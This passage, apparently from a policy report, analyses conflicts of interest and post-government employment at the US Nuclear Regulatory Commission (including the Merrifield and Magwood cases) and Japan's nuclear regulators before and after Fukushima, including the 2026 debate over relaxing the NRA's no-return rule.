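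The NRC can also draw on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, established by law, that advises the commissioners on reactor hazards. In November 2026 the agency announced a rule to focus the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Nieh said this would direct the committee's expertise to where it mattered most, and its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, according to Newsroom America.

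Concentrating a small panel on the hardest questions is sensible when experts are scarce. But the NRC's depleted staff may then review more of the familiar technology without the panel's help, and familiar equipment can also fail dangerously, as the relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island did.

Another new NRC rule lets companies applying for commercial licences reuse analysis and test data from reactor projects at the Departments of Energy and Defense. The start-up Valar Atomics supported the rule, while the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, was sceptical, FedScoop reported. Reusing data reduces the number of tests, but the NRC says it will still evaluate each commercial project independently. To do that, it needs reviewers with the skill to judge whether a result from a small military reactor applies to a commercial power plant.

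### Whether exit rules put people off

Limits on later jobs could worsen the shortage if they deter good recruits. Consistent with this, Law and Long reported that utility commissioners had less expertise in US states with such limits. A more dramatic episode came in 1978 and 1979, when Congress briefly adopted much stricter limits for senior federal officials.

The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 would have extended the restrictions to behind-the-scenes work. As Morgan describes it, the Act made it a felony for a former senior official to help someone else represent a client on a matter that had been under the official's responsibility, even by giving private advice in their own office. In the eight months before the Act was due to take effect, many high-level officials suggested they might resign to avoid it.

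Congress gave way and passed an amendment, which President Carter signed in June 1979, less than two weeks before the deadline. It limited the ban on assistance to help given in person at an appearance before the government. Without the amendment, an NRC manager who had overseen a reactor application would have been barred from coaching the applicant's staff behind the scenes while the restriction lasted.

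The episode is evidence that officials disliked the rule, but weaker evidence that the rule would have damaged the government. Threatening to resign is much easier than resigning, and the people making the threats had an interest in a looser law. Congress changed the rule first, so nobody found out how many would have left. The threats also came from serving officials who had not expected the restriction when they took the job. A recruit who knows the rule in advance can decide whether the pay and the work make up for it.

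Congress also made exceptions for scientific and technical expertise. Former officials could communicate with their old agency solely to provide scientific or technological information, under procedures the agency accepted. An agency head could also exempt someone with outstanding technical qualifications from the bans on representing others by publicly certifying that the person's participation in a particular matter would serve the national interest. A strict rule with such an exception would let a nuclear regulator consult a scarce specialist without giving every former manager the same access.

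## Investigated cases at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

An investigator who can subpoena documents and question colleagues may discover what an official did while an industry job was a possibility, which career records don't show. The NRC's Inspector General investigated Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield's conduct after he left for a nuclear construction company in 2007. Critics later raised similar concerns about Commissioner William Magwood, and journalists questioned the conduct of Seth Cohen, a government lawyer who advised the agency. There is no public finding that Magwood or Cohen broke the law.

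### Jeffrey Merrifield's job search

Merrifield became a commissioner in October 1998, and his second term expired on 30 June 2007, according to the NRC's list of former commissioners. The main rule he had to follow while looking for his next job was Section 208, the criminal law that bars officials from working on matters affecting a company with which they are negotiating for a job.

Most of the public information about his search comes from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2007), a watchdog group that complained about him in September 2007. Two years later, it obtained hundreds of pages from the Inspector General's investigation. POGO was a party to the dispute and chose which findings to publicise. Its quotations from the file are better evidence than its descriptions of Merrifield as the industry's "handmaiden" and "lapdog".

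| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Merrifield hires a Philadelphia lawyer to look for a job for him |
| 17 April 2007 | The commission approves a rule he has championed, which eases restrictions on construction work at nuclear plants |
| May and June 2007 | He contacts companies himself and votes on two matters that could benefit them |
| 25 June 2007 | The commission approves recommendations, from a task force he chairs, for licensing new plants faster |
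| Around the end of June 2007 | The Shaw Group pays for him and his family to visit Louisiana |
| 30 June 2007 | His term ends; he has already signed a contract with Shaw |
| 11 July 2007 | Shaw announces that he will be vice president of its Power Group |
| August 2009 | He adds the trip to his financial disclosure report |
| October 2009 | POGO publishes the Inspector General's findings |

Shaw's announcement came 11 days after his term ended, or 12 by POGO's count.

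The arrangement with the lawyer was a sensible precaution, because a commissioner who does not know which companies are interested in him cannot favour them. Merrifield told Bloomberg News that a "Chinese wall" separated him from the lawyer. According to Talking Points Memo's *Bush Nuclear Regulator Contacted Potential Employers With Business Before Agency*, the Inspector General accepted that Merrifield had at first tried to insulate himself, but found that in his last two months he stopped using the lawyer and approached companies directly.

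At the NRC's annual conference in 2007, Merrifield asked a licensee's chief executive why the executive had not contacted him with a job offer. Dale Klein, then the NRC's chairman, considered this "possibly inappropriate". When no offers came, Merrifield asked the chief executive of Exelon, the largest nuclear utility, to recommend him to Shaw and General Electric. The Exelon executive did so, and Merrifield later called him for advice on what pay to ask for.

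Section 208 may not have covered the favour from Exelon, which seems to have only given Merrifield a reference and not been a possible employer. But Exelon held NRC licences, and a serving commissioner now owed its chief executive a favour. The impartiality rule might have required Merrifield to step aside from Exelon's cases, though that would have depended on someone knowing about the phone calls.

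### The two votes and the unwritten recusals

The Inspector General found that Merrifield had voted on two matters that "could have potentially" benefited Shaw, Westinghouse and General Electric while he was discussing jobs with them, according to POGO's *IG Found Former NRC Commissioner Merrifield Violated Ethics Laws*. He approved China's purchase of AP1000 reactors, in which Shaw had a financial interest. He also supported a change to the criteria for emergency cooling systems that would help Westinghouse, in which Shaw held a 20% stake. He cast both votes despite advice from the NRC's General Counsel.

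The investigators also found that Merrifield took part in 27 final decisions that could have benefited licensees or their contractors. The two votes are more serious than this count, because almost any commission decision could benefit a licensee.

Merrifield recused himself from some matters, but he told his staff orally and did not give them a list of the companies concerned. One staff member told investigators that Merrifield wanted to keep his job search private, and that a written record could have become public through a freedom of information request. An industry vice president called the process "odd".

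Without a list, Merrifield's staff could not reliably stop the wrong papers from reaching him. In the emergency cooling vote, for example, an assistant who knew that he was talking to Shaw would also have needed to know that Shaw part-owned Westinghouse and that the new criteria would help Westinghouse. The General Counsel's staff could have worked out that connection from a written list.

POGO also told Gregory Jaczko, who had become chairman by the time it obtained the file, that NRC commissioners and staff did not think conflict-of-interest restrictions should apply to vendors or to licensees' contractors. If that was their view, it was hard to reconcile with the agency's ban on commissioners owning shares in these companies, because a job with one of them is usually worth far more than a few shares.

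### His replies, and whether the search changed his decisions

Merrifield told the Washington Post by email that his job search had "no impact on any decision" he made as a commissioner. Even if true, this would not be a defense to the legal charge, because Section 208 forbids the participation itself, regardless of the official's motives or how he would otherwise have voted. The findings do not show whether the search affected his votes, which matters a great deal in judging whether the revolving door weakens regulation.

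Merrifield championed the construction rule in April, when the lawyer was already looking for work on his behalf, and POGO argued that few companies stood to gain more from it than Shaw. His support could reflect either going easier on the industry in hope of a job or a sincere belief that licensing was too slow. A majority of his colleagues also had to agree with him before the rule could pass.

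He was also short of job offers. If companies reliably rewarded lenient commissioners, one who had spent months promoting faster licensing should not have needed a utility executive to recommend him, though he may have expected a reward that companies were slow to provide. The commission also did not accept everything he wanted. In its 2007 letter, POGO said the commission had approved his task force's recommendations, but in its press release on the same events, it acknowledged that the NRC had rejected several that were highly favourable to the industry.

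The trip to Louisiana raises a separate question about Merrifield's honesty. In July 2007, a few weeks after the four-day visit to his new employer, he filled out the financial disclosure report required of departing officials and left out the trip. He later said he had omitted it "inadvertently", according to POGO's *Former NRC Commissioner Failed to Disclose $3,000 Trip from Future Employer*. Deliberately withholding the information could have led to criminal charges or a civil fine of up to $11,000.

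POGO gave two accounts of what led Merrifield to disclose the trip. Its press release said he amended his report in August 2009 after POGO asked the NRC for a copy. Its letter to Jaczko said he disclosed the job offer and $3,552.47 of travel paid for by potential employers only after the Inspector General had subpoenaed his records. Both the request and the subpoena could have contributed to the disclosure. In either account, the NRC's routine checks on disclosure reports had missed the trip for two years.

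### The decision not to prosecute

The Inspector General referred the case to the Justice Department, and the US Attorney's Office for southern Maryland declined to prosecute. Talking Points Memo wrote that Merrifield was facing a criminal probe, but the office had apparently declined the case before POGO released the findings.

The Inspector General's phrase "could have potentially" falls well short of the direct and predictable effect that Section 208 requires, which may have been one weakness of the case. Prosecutors would have had to show that the sale to China or the new cooling criteria would affect Shaw in a way Merrifield foresaw, and that his talks with the company had already become negotiations when he voted. POGO did not report the prosecutors' reasons, so this explanation is a guess.

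POGO considered the refusal part of a pattern. POGO's *Exposing Corruption and Preventing Abuse of Power* cited data from the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a research centre that compiles federal enforcement records. According to those data, the southern Maryland office declined all 20 Section 208 referrals it received from 2004 to 2008.

The figure covers only one prosecutor's office, which could receive referrals from federal agencies in its area other than the NRC. A referral under Section 208 can also concern an official's shares or a spouse's business instead of a new job. Still, the figure suggests that an official in southern Maryland had little reason to fear prosecution under Section 208 in those years. It doesn't show whether the prosecutors were uninterested or the referrals were weak.

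The NRC's own figures from the period do not count job moves separately. Three issues of the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Office of the Inspector General Semiannual Report to Congress* (two from 2008 and one from 2009) record seven referrals to the Justice Department between October 2007 and March 2008, eight in the following six months, and five in the six months after that. These also add up to 20, but only by coincidence, since they cover every kind of suspected crime.

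The NRC has continued to refer suspected conflicts of interest and has sent at least some formal notices of these referrals since 2021, according to its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, dated 25 November 2025. The agency released the notices with personal details removed. The notices can concern any financial conflict, so even a full count would overstate the number of cases about jobs.

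POGO also wanted the Justice Department to bring a civil case, which has a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial, and pressed Vice President Biden to support this. It wanted the NRC to bar Merrifield from contact with the agency for as long as the rules allowed. Merrifield stayed in the nuclear field, later working as a lawyer at the firm Pillsbury and appearing on a conference panel with the heads of two reactor start-ups, as described in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *New Nuclear is Real*.

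### William Magwood's months between two jobs

Magwood stayed at the NRC for about five months after announcing his next job. In the autumn of 2013 he applied to lead the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body within the OECD. He announced in March 2014 that he had got the post and would start in September. He planned to remain a commissioner until late August.

In June two lawyers acting for 34 environmental organisations and individuals demanded that Magwood resign and asked him to disqualify himself retroactively from every decision he had made since applying to the NEA. A month later, in *President Obama Must Seek Resignation of NRC's Magwood*, POGO asked the president to seek his resignation. Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, joined others in a motion to exclude him from the licensing of Fermi 3, a proposed reactor in Michigan.

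Friends of the Earth and its allies wanted the NRC to postpone two votes due on 26 August, five days before Magwood left. One was on a rule expressing confidence that spent fuel could stay safely above ground for many years without a permanent repository. The other was on lifting the suspension of reactor licensing decisions that the NRC had imposed after a court struck down the previous rule. The new rule was not due until October, so the NRC could have voted after Magwood left and still met the deadline.

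The objectors argued that the post created a conflict, although it was not with a company, because the NEA promotes nuclear energy and some of its member governments own or sponsor companies that hold or have applied for US reactor licences. POGO suggested that Magwood might therefore have broken Section 208.

The spent fuel rule seems unlikely to have a direct and predictable effect on the NEA's finances. The rule would have to help a state-owned company, the company's success would have to matter to its government, and the government would then have to give the NEA more money. The description of the NEA is also one-sided, because the agency also runs safety research and brings regulators together.

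The objectors had a stronger argument about impartiality. According to POGO, the NRC had previously judged its commissioners by the standard for federal judges, who must step aside when someone could reasonably question their impartiality. This standard, which does not require a financial interest, was the basis for the Fermi 3 motion. The proposed reactor was the prototype of a General Electric-Hitachi design that several countries were considering, and the motion alleged that the NEA was promoting the design. If so, Magwood would be helping to decide a case whose outcome mattered to his next employer.

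POGO reported that Magwood refused to resign or recuse himself. There is no public finding that he broke a rule. POGO had opposed his appointment to the NRC in 2009 because he had founded a consultancy and run a company that developed ways to finance nuclear power, so POGO was not a neutral judge of his conduct.

POGO's most ambitious claim was that recusal would not have been enough. It argued that if Magwood had to stay out of everything that affected the nuclear industry, he could not do his job and should leave at once. By that reasoning, any commissioner who accepted a post in nuclear energy would have to resign the same day. Such a rule would remove the conflict, but it would also encourage commissioners to delay formally accepting an offer, or to keep it quiet, until their last week. Merrifield's critics could not challenge him because, unlike Magwood, he had hidden where he was going.

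### Ho Nieh and Douglas Weaver as recruits from industry

Nieh and Weaver came to the commission from the industry in December 2025, so their conflicts concern former employers. President Trump then made Nieh chairman, and the NRC announced the appointment on 8 January 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026). There is no public finding that either man has broken a recusal rule.

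Nominees who need Senate confirmation list their recusals in a written ethics agreement that the public can read. This improves on Merrifield's oral instructions because a company's opponents can check a vote against the list. The agreements can be stricter than the ordinary one-year recusal, but they normally follow it.

The ordinary recusal would bar Nieh from Southern Nuclear's own cases but not from general rules. The executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC nine months to propose a wholesale revision of its regulations and 18 months to finish it, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). Those deadlines fall in late February and late November 2026, so Nieh's year of recusal would cover almost exactly the period in which the commission was due to rewrite the rules for every reactor in the country, and he could vote on all of them.

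His votes on the new rules are not improper for that reason. A general rule affects every licensee, and a commissioner who could not vote on one could do little of the job. If he had kept a financial stake in Southern Nuclear, Section 208 could still have barred him from working on some of the rules. But his case shows that recusal from a former employer's matters restricts a commissioner very little when the agency is mainly writing rules. As chairman, Nieh also has authority over the agency's administration and staff, so he can influence their priorities without casting a vote.

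Weaver's recusals are more complicated because he ran a consultancy. The rule treats a consultant's clients much like former employers, so he would have to stay out of cases involving any company he had advised in the past year. That would include Westinghouse only if he had worked for it during that year. A consultant with many clients could be recused from more cases than a recruit who had spent a decade at one utility, even if he knew each client less well.

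The rules also treat the two directions of the revolving door unequally. An NRC manager who reviews an application may never represent the applicant in that case. Someone who prepared an application for a vendor and then joined the NRC would normally be free of the one-year rule long before the case ended. This is a practical concern for Weaver, who worked on AP1000 licence amendments. In formal hearings, the stricter standard for judges might keep him out of an old case, and the agency can ask for a longer recusal whenever his impartiality is in doubt. But no rule as clear as the lifetime ban applies to people who arrive from the industry.

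### Seth Cohen's move to a fuel company

Cohen became a senior adviser to the NRC in 2025, when he was about five years out of law school and had no significant experience in nuclear law or policy. He had entered government through the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk. He became chief counsel for nuclear policy at the Department of Energy in November 2025 and left government in June 2026. On 14 August the nuclear fuel company Standard Nuclear announced that he had joined its board, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Standard Nuclear adds Cohen to board of directors* (2026).

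Cohen's conduct in government worried some of his colleagues. ProPublica's investigation identified him as the official who handed out Valar Atomics hats at the NRC. At a meeting in Idaho in the summer of 2025, he repeatedly played down health and safety concerns. When staff raised the risk of radiation near test sites, he replied that few people lived near one site in Utah. He also told attendees to assume that the NRC would do whatever the administration said. Cohen did not respond to ProPublica's requests for comment, and the NRC declined to comment.

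None of this shows that he did Standard Nuclear a favour. ProPublica linked him to a different company, Valar Atomics. The White House's policy of approving reactors quickly explains his remarks in Idaho more easily than a job offer does. An official who believed in that policy, or who wanted to please the president, would have behaved the same way with no intention of working in the industry.

No one has shown that the job itself was illegal. US law let Cohen join the board at once and advise the company behind the scenes, as long as he observes the usual contact bans. Standard Nuclear praised his "legal, regulatory and federal policy experience" when it announced the appointment. The month before, it had added Don Moul, a former chief executive of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility that runs nuclear plants.

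The public does not know when Cohen and Standard Nuclear began to talk. Section 208 required him to stay out of matters affecting the company only if the talks began while he was still chief counsel, before he left in June. The announcement came about two months after his departure, so either timing is possible. Merrifield's talks with Shaw also looked like speculation until investigators subpoenaed his records.

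### A conflict with no job move

Officials can have a conflict of interest without leaving one job for another. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found such a conflict on the committee that advises the agency on medical uses of radioactive material. Two of its 13 members held leadership positions in a professional organisation while the committee was considering matters related to a petition for a new rule. The organisation promoted the interests of people and institutions that the NRC regulates and actively opposed the petition.

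The Inspector General described this as an appearance of a conflict of interest. The two members were already part of the industry, so the apparent conflict did not depend on any future reward from it. Cooling-off periods do not address such ties, and the NRC's requirement to get permission for certain outside work exempts advisory committee members. Recusal could have dealt with the problem, but it would have meant losing two experts who were presumably appointed for their practical knowledge.

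### Why so few cases become public

The Merrifield case became public because an outside group, POGO, kept pursuing it. POGO noticed Shaw's announcement, complained to the NRC, and requested Merrifield's disclosure reports and then the investigation file. The Inspector General's office at first withheld all 4,000 pages, saying their release could interfere with enforcement proceedings. POGO appealed, citing sources in the NRC's enforcement division who said there were no such proceedings. It eventually got part of the file and summarised the findings in a letter to President Obama on 28 October 2009 (POGO, 2009). The next week, the Society of Environmental Journalists' *IG Finds Former NRC Commissioner Hid Ethics Violations* (2009) presented the case as a success for freedom of information.

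Few officials attract that much attention, and companies rarely announce that they have hired an inspector. An official who goes easy on a company in the hope of a job but never gets one is even harder to detect, because there is no job change to investigate.

The Inspector General's responsibilities include investigating "promises of future employment for favorable regulatory treatment". In the six months to March 2026, the office opened 21 NRC investigations, completed 11 and had 45 active. Its report to Congress summarised seven, including ones on pandemic relief fraud and the release of confidential information. None of the seven titles suggests a job move. This is only weak evidence that cases involving job moves are rare, because the report does not describe most of the active investigations and the period ended before Cohen left the government.

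The office has also faced complaints about its own independence. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, two former employees alleged that it had buried one critical report and dropped an investigation into whether the NRC used outdated methods to predict the damage from an aircraft crash, according to Scientific American's *Whistleblowers Say Nuclear Regulatory Commission Watchdog Is Losing Its Bite*. The allegations concerned technical cases, not job moves, but if they are true, a lack of findings from the office is less reassuring.

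The Merrifield case shows how the rules can fail. Merrifield did not put his recusals in writing, the agency did not notice that his disclosure report was incomplete, and prosecutors declined to pursue the case. The case does not show how often such failures happen, because the NRC does not publish how many officials looked for industry jobs while in office or how many of them mishandled a conflict. One proven case among 42 commissioners could mean that the problem is rare, or that it is common and seldom discovered.

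## Japan before and after the Fukushima accident

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down. Critics often cite the accident as proof that the revolving door does harm, because Japanese officials had been taking jobs at power companies after retirement for half a century. Japan then replaced its regulator and restricted where the new regulator's staff could work after leaving.

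### Retirement posts at the power companies

Amakudari, or "descent from heaven", is the Japanese practice of retired officials taking posts in industries their ministry supervised. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) supervised the electricity industry. It promoted nuclear power and also housed the safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA).

After the accident, METI found that 68 of its former elite officials had taken top positions at the country's 12 electricity suppliers over 50 years, and that 13 held senior positions there at the time of the count, The Japan Times reported in 2011. The count leaves out lower-ranking officials and anyone who went to a reactor vendor or a trade association. But it includes people whose jobs had little to do with reactors, since one of the 12 suppliers, Okinawa Electric, has never run one.

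Amakudari differs from an American exit move because the ministry traditionally helped to arrange it. Senior officials left when their contemporaries overtook them, and the ministry found them new posts, some of which became customary. *Japan's Nuclear Village* (Kingston 2012) reports that Yukio Edano, a METI minister after the accident, acknowledged that TEPCO had long reserved one of its vice-presidencies for a METI retiree. A reserved post is a very visible form of the unspoken promise in De Chiara and Schwarz's model. But an official who relied on the ministry for a post also had to please the ministry, which wanted more reactors.

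The best-known case is Toru Ishida, who ran METI's energy agency until August 2010. According to Kingston, he had drafted a national plan to build 14 new reactors and became a top adviser at TEPCO in January 2011. He resigned in April, after the accident drew attention to the appointment.

Ishida's move was easier than it would have been a few years earlier. Until the end of 2008, officials who had left government less than two years earlier needed approval to join a company closely connected with their recent official work. A reform then banned ministries from arranging jobs for their staff but dropped the two-year restriction. It also created a commission to monitor retirees' jobs, but the commission had no members until March 2012.

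Ishida's case is still weak evidence about how the revolving door affects safety. He had worked in the part of METI that promoted energy, and he had been at TEPCO for about two months when the tsunami struck. There is no public evidence that he had any part in NISA's decision in February 2011 to let the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi keep running past 40 years, despite reservations about its maintenance record and about cracks in its backup diesel generators. NISA had approved similar extensions at two other old plants before he joined TEPCO.

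### What the investigators meant by capture

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own commission to investigate the accident. Its ten members included scientists, lawyers, doctors and a former diplomat, and they held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The commission published its findings in July 2012 in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*.

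The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. In a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, it attributed the root causes to organisational and regulatory systems "rather than issues relating to the competency of any specific individual". It used the term capture to mean a reversal of roles, in which the companies led the regulators. The Japanese text calls the regulators the companies' *toriko*, or captives.

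One of its examples concerns a total loss of power at a plant, as happened at Fukushima Daiichi. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body of experts that double-checked METI's work, decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long blackout. It then asked the power companies to write the justification. In Kingston's account, which also ends in the companies' favor, officials first urged them to improve their backup power in 1993 and then backed down.

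The investigators attributed regulatory capture mainly to two causes: regulators knew less than the companies and so could not win technical arguments with them, and NISA was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power. Both the regulators and the companies had also insisted for years that the plants were safe. A demanding new rule would have implied that existing reactors were unsafe, and could have helped residents who were suing to close them.

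Staff rotation further weakened the regulators' expertise and independence. METI, like other Japanese ministries, moved its officials to new posts every two or three years, so an official could inspect reactors, then promote them, then move to unrelated work. This left them little time to learn the subject and made their next promotion depend on a ministry that wanted the reactors to run. The investigators recommended that a new regulator's staff be permanently barred from returning to such a ministry, and listed this under professional competence and commitment rather than independence.

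The commission wrote much less about retirees' jobs in its summary than about either of these causes. The claim that amakudari caused the accident goes well beyond the commission's report.

### Whether the jobs made regulators lenient

Kingston does make that stronger claim. He argues that amakudari gave officials a reason to enforce the rules perfunctorily in order to improve their job prospects, and he treats it as the embodiment of capture in Japan. He has plenty of examples of lax regulation:

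- In 2000 a whistleblower told the ministry that TEPCO had been falsifying repair records since the 1980s. Officials told TEPCO that it had a whistleblower.
- In 2006 new safety guidelines called on power companies to improve their defences against tsunamis. NISA did not follow up.
- After the accident, the government let the companies carry out computerised safety tests of their own reactors, and NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed the results.

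The first example is the most suspicious, because the warning had no obvious honest regulatory purpose. But none of the examples identifies an official who was lenient and then got a job for it. An official who thought METI's task was to keep the reactors running would have done the same things.

The blackout decision suggests that job prospects were not the main cause. The Nuclear Safety Commission was outside METI, and its leading members were mostly academics who did not rely on METI for a retirement post. Haruki Madarame, a nuclear engineer who chaired the commission from 2010 to 2012, testified for a power company in 2007 that worrying about two backup generators failing at once would "make it impossible to ever build anything". After the accident, he admitted to the Diet that he and his colleagues had succumbed to a blind belief in Japanese technology. They seem to have shared the industry's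 outlook, although academics can also have financial reasons to please the industry, such as research grants.

METI's count doesn't support Kingston's argument much either. Five of the 68 retirees went to TEPCO, slightly fewer than the average for the 12 companies, even though TEPCO was the largest. If regulators were more lenient toward companies that hired more retirees, TEPCO should not have stood out. But the rank of the jobs may have mattered more than the number, since a guaranteed vice-presidency is valuable.

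The regulators also lacked information in one important case. TEPCO's research in 2008 indicated that a very large tsunami could hit Fukushima Daiichi, but the company did not give NISA the findings until 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. A stricter NISA might have demanded them sooner. The investigators found that NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but had given TEPCO no specific instructions to deal with this risk.

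The evidence shows that amakudari and lax regulation occurred together in the same ministry, but not that one caused the other. An accident inquiry is poorly suited to showing causation because it studies one company and one disaster. Statistical work on retired officials across all Japanese industries can at least compare companies that hired many of them with those that hired few. The jobs that retired officials took in the industry may have contributed to lax regulation. They may also have come about because the ministry and the industry saw themselves as partners, and partners would naturally exchange people.

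### The rules written in 2012

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2012. It has five commissioners and a staff of about 1,000, and it is attached to the environment ministry instead of METI. Three sets of rules restrict careers there, and each covers a different group of people or direction of movement.

The no-return rule in the government's bill barred only senior officials from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear power. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), then in opposition, joined the Communists and others in demanding that it cover everyone, and the government agreed, according to an editorial in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, *主張/異動ルールの緩和/原子力規制の独立をくずすな* (2026) ("Relaxing the transfer rule: do not undermine the independence of nuclear regulation").

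For the first five years, until 2017, the law allowed exceptions when an official's motivation or aptitude made a transfer unavoidable. The parliamentary investigators, who reported two weeks after the law passed, wanted no exceptions, even at the start. The exceptions were practical because most of the first staff came from the bodies that the NRA replaced, and some had not chosen to leave METI for good. The law's wording still leaves room to argue about which bodies "promote" nuclear power, because most of METI's work has nothing to do with reactors.

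The second set of rules concerns the commissioners. Under guidelines that the government issued in July 2012, a nominee could not have worked for a nuclear company or industry body in the previous three years, or personally received ¥500,000 or more in a year from one such company. Nominees had to declare donations to their research, but these did not disqualify them. *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*, a 2017 policy brief by Katsuta and Suzuki, describes the three-year bar as applying to "staff members". It cannot apply to ordinary staff, because the NRA regularly hires and borrows people from nuclear companies. The bar on commissioners was in guidelines, not in law, so a later government could disregard it without the Diet's approval.

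The general civil service law contains the main restrictions on officials taking jobs at companies. Ministries may not find posts for their officials. Serving officials may not look for work at companies they deal with, and for two years after leaving they may not lobby their old office about matters connected with their recent work. Officials may take a job if they start looking only after they retire and find it without the ministry's help. Shimbun Akahata describes the NRA's staff as banned from all nuclear industry jobs. Such a ban would go further than the general law, though the act that created the NRA called for limits on later jobs that would damage public trust.

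### Satoru Tanaka's appointment

Within two years, the guidelines for commissioners failed to prevent the nomination of someone with recent industry ties. In May 2014 the government, by then led by the LDP, nominated Satoru Tanaka, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Tokyo (not Shunichi Tanaka, who was then the NRA's chairman). Satoru Tanaka had been a director of the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's main association, until 2012. He had also received payments from a foundation linked to TEPCO and research donations that included money from a reactor vendor.

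Tanaka's directorship alone seemed to rule him out under the guidelines, because it had ended less than three years earlier. Environment minister Nobuteru Ishihara responded that the government had not taken the guidelines into account because they belonged to the previous administration. The Diet approved the nomination in June, and Tanaka took office in September.

Tanaka's critics were also unhappy about who was leaving. One of the two departing commissioners, Kunihiko Shimazaki, was a seismologist whose demands on earthquake risk had frustrated power companies. The other, Kenzo Oshima, was the former diplomat who had served on the parliamentary investigation. Japan had other nuclear engineers, so the government did not have to choose one whom the guidelines excluded. The government could fairly argue, though, that without an engineer of Tanaka's standing the commission would be short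 of the expertise that the same investigation had found lacking.

Tanaka stayed for ten years, and his record gives no clear sign of favouritism. In February 2023 the commissioners voted four to one for a new system of safety checks to accompany the removal of the NRA's limit on reactor lifetimes. Tanaka voted in favour, as did three colleagues whose appointments had been much less controversial, so his industry ties are not needed to explain his vote. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, had joined on the same day as Tanaka. In August 2024, a month before both men left, the commission approved a draft decision to refuse the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga, the first refusal under the post-accident rules, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

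### Former ministry officials at the top

The no-return rule limits where NRA officials can go next but doesn't bar anyone from the NRA because of where they worked before. In July 2022, for the first time since the NRA opened, its three most senior staff posts all went to officials who had started their careers at METI. Critics saw this as METI regaining control of nuclear regulation.

A more innocent explanation is that experienced METI staff moved to the NRA in 2012, the rule stopped them from going back, and some had risen to the top ten years later. As the rule intended, they could no longer expect a promotion from METI, but they still had former colleagues there. The NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff in much the same way.

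A dispute that began the same summer strengthened the critics' case. The prime minister had asked for ways to run reactors for longer than 60 years. Documents from a whistleblower suggested that the NRA started work on this before 5 October 2022, when, in the official account, its commissioners learned of METI's plans at a public meeting and first told their staff to work on the consequences. Hajime Matsukubo's *原子力規制庁の運転期間延長事前検討の分析* ("An analysis of the regulator's advance study of longer operating periods", 2022), prepared for the anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), set out a timeline in which the NRA had assigned three officials to the subject at the start of September 2022. NRA staff had also been meeting METI's energy agency informally since July.

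Some contact between the two was unavoidable, because the change affected laws that both administered. The problem was that it took place in private and before the commissioners had asked for it. The no-return rule could not have prevented this, because it did not require anyone to change jobs, but disclosure might have. The NRA now publishes a log of its commissioners' meetings with regulated companies and with the bodies covered by the no-return rule. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *被規制者及びノーリターンルール対象組織との面談について（委員）* (2026) ("Meetings with regulated companies and organisations under the no-return rule"), an extract from June 2026, records even a two-minute courtesy call by TEPCO managers.

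Industry can influence the regulator more directly through staff on loan. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) reported that regulated companies and their subcontractors had placed employees in the NRA's licensing departments and regional offices, and that the number of staff on loan from the private sector had risen significantly since 2012. These employees are not allowed to handle their own company's business or hold a post that could grant it a licence, and CNIC accepts that they are a small share of the staff. But they expect to return to their company, while NRA officials are not allowed to return even to METI. The rules are therefore stricter about moves within government than about loans from licensees.

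### Pressure to relax the no-return rule

By 2026 the LDP wanted to loosen the rule it had once insisted on extending. In June 2023, a party committee's *原子力安全規制・原子力防災の充実・強化等に関する提言* ("Proposals on strengthening nuclear safety regulation and emergency preparedness") had already called for more exchange of staff between the regulator, universities and industry. The party then found support in a review by the IAEA. The agency's experts examined Japan's regulatory system from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and the agency sent its report in May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026).

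The IAEA recommended that the government maintain and encourage the mobility of the NRA's staff. The recommendation does not mention the no-return rule, but on 8 June the LDP cited the recommendation when urging Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to relax the rule. Within a week, the press reported that the government was considering a change in the law. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, told a Diet committee on 17 June that a change would raise concerns about the NRA's independence and needed careful study, Shimbun Akahata reported.

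The rule was still in force in September, when the NRA's staff put a personnel strategy to the commissioners. Nuclear Regulation Authority's *原子力規制委員会人事戦略の策定* (2026) ("Drawing up a personnel strategy") proposes more exchanges with other ministries, local governments and the private sector. It commits the NRA to identifying how the no-return rule and the limits on later jobs hinder staff mobility, while protecting independence, but proposes no specific amendment. JAIF (2026), the industry association where Tanaka had been a director, reported on 4 September that the NRA had settled on the strategy.

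These proposals respond to a real shortage of staff. About half of the NRA's staff, and about 55% of its technical staff, are 50 or older. Only 16% of the experienced people who applied from 2023 to 2025 wanted to work on reviews or inspections, which are the NRA's core work. It recruited nine such people in the 2025 fiscal year and had recruited one so far in 2026. The government's response includes a new "command center" in which METI, the NRA, power companies and plant developers would plan together how to train and recruit nuclear personnel, according to The Japan News' *Government to Establish ‘Command Center’ for Developing Nuclear Power Personnel* (2026).

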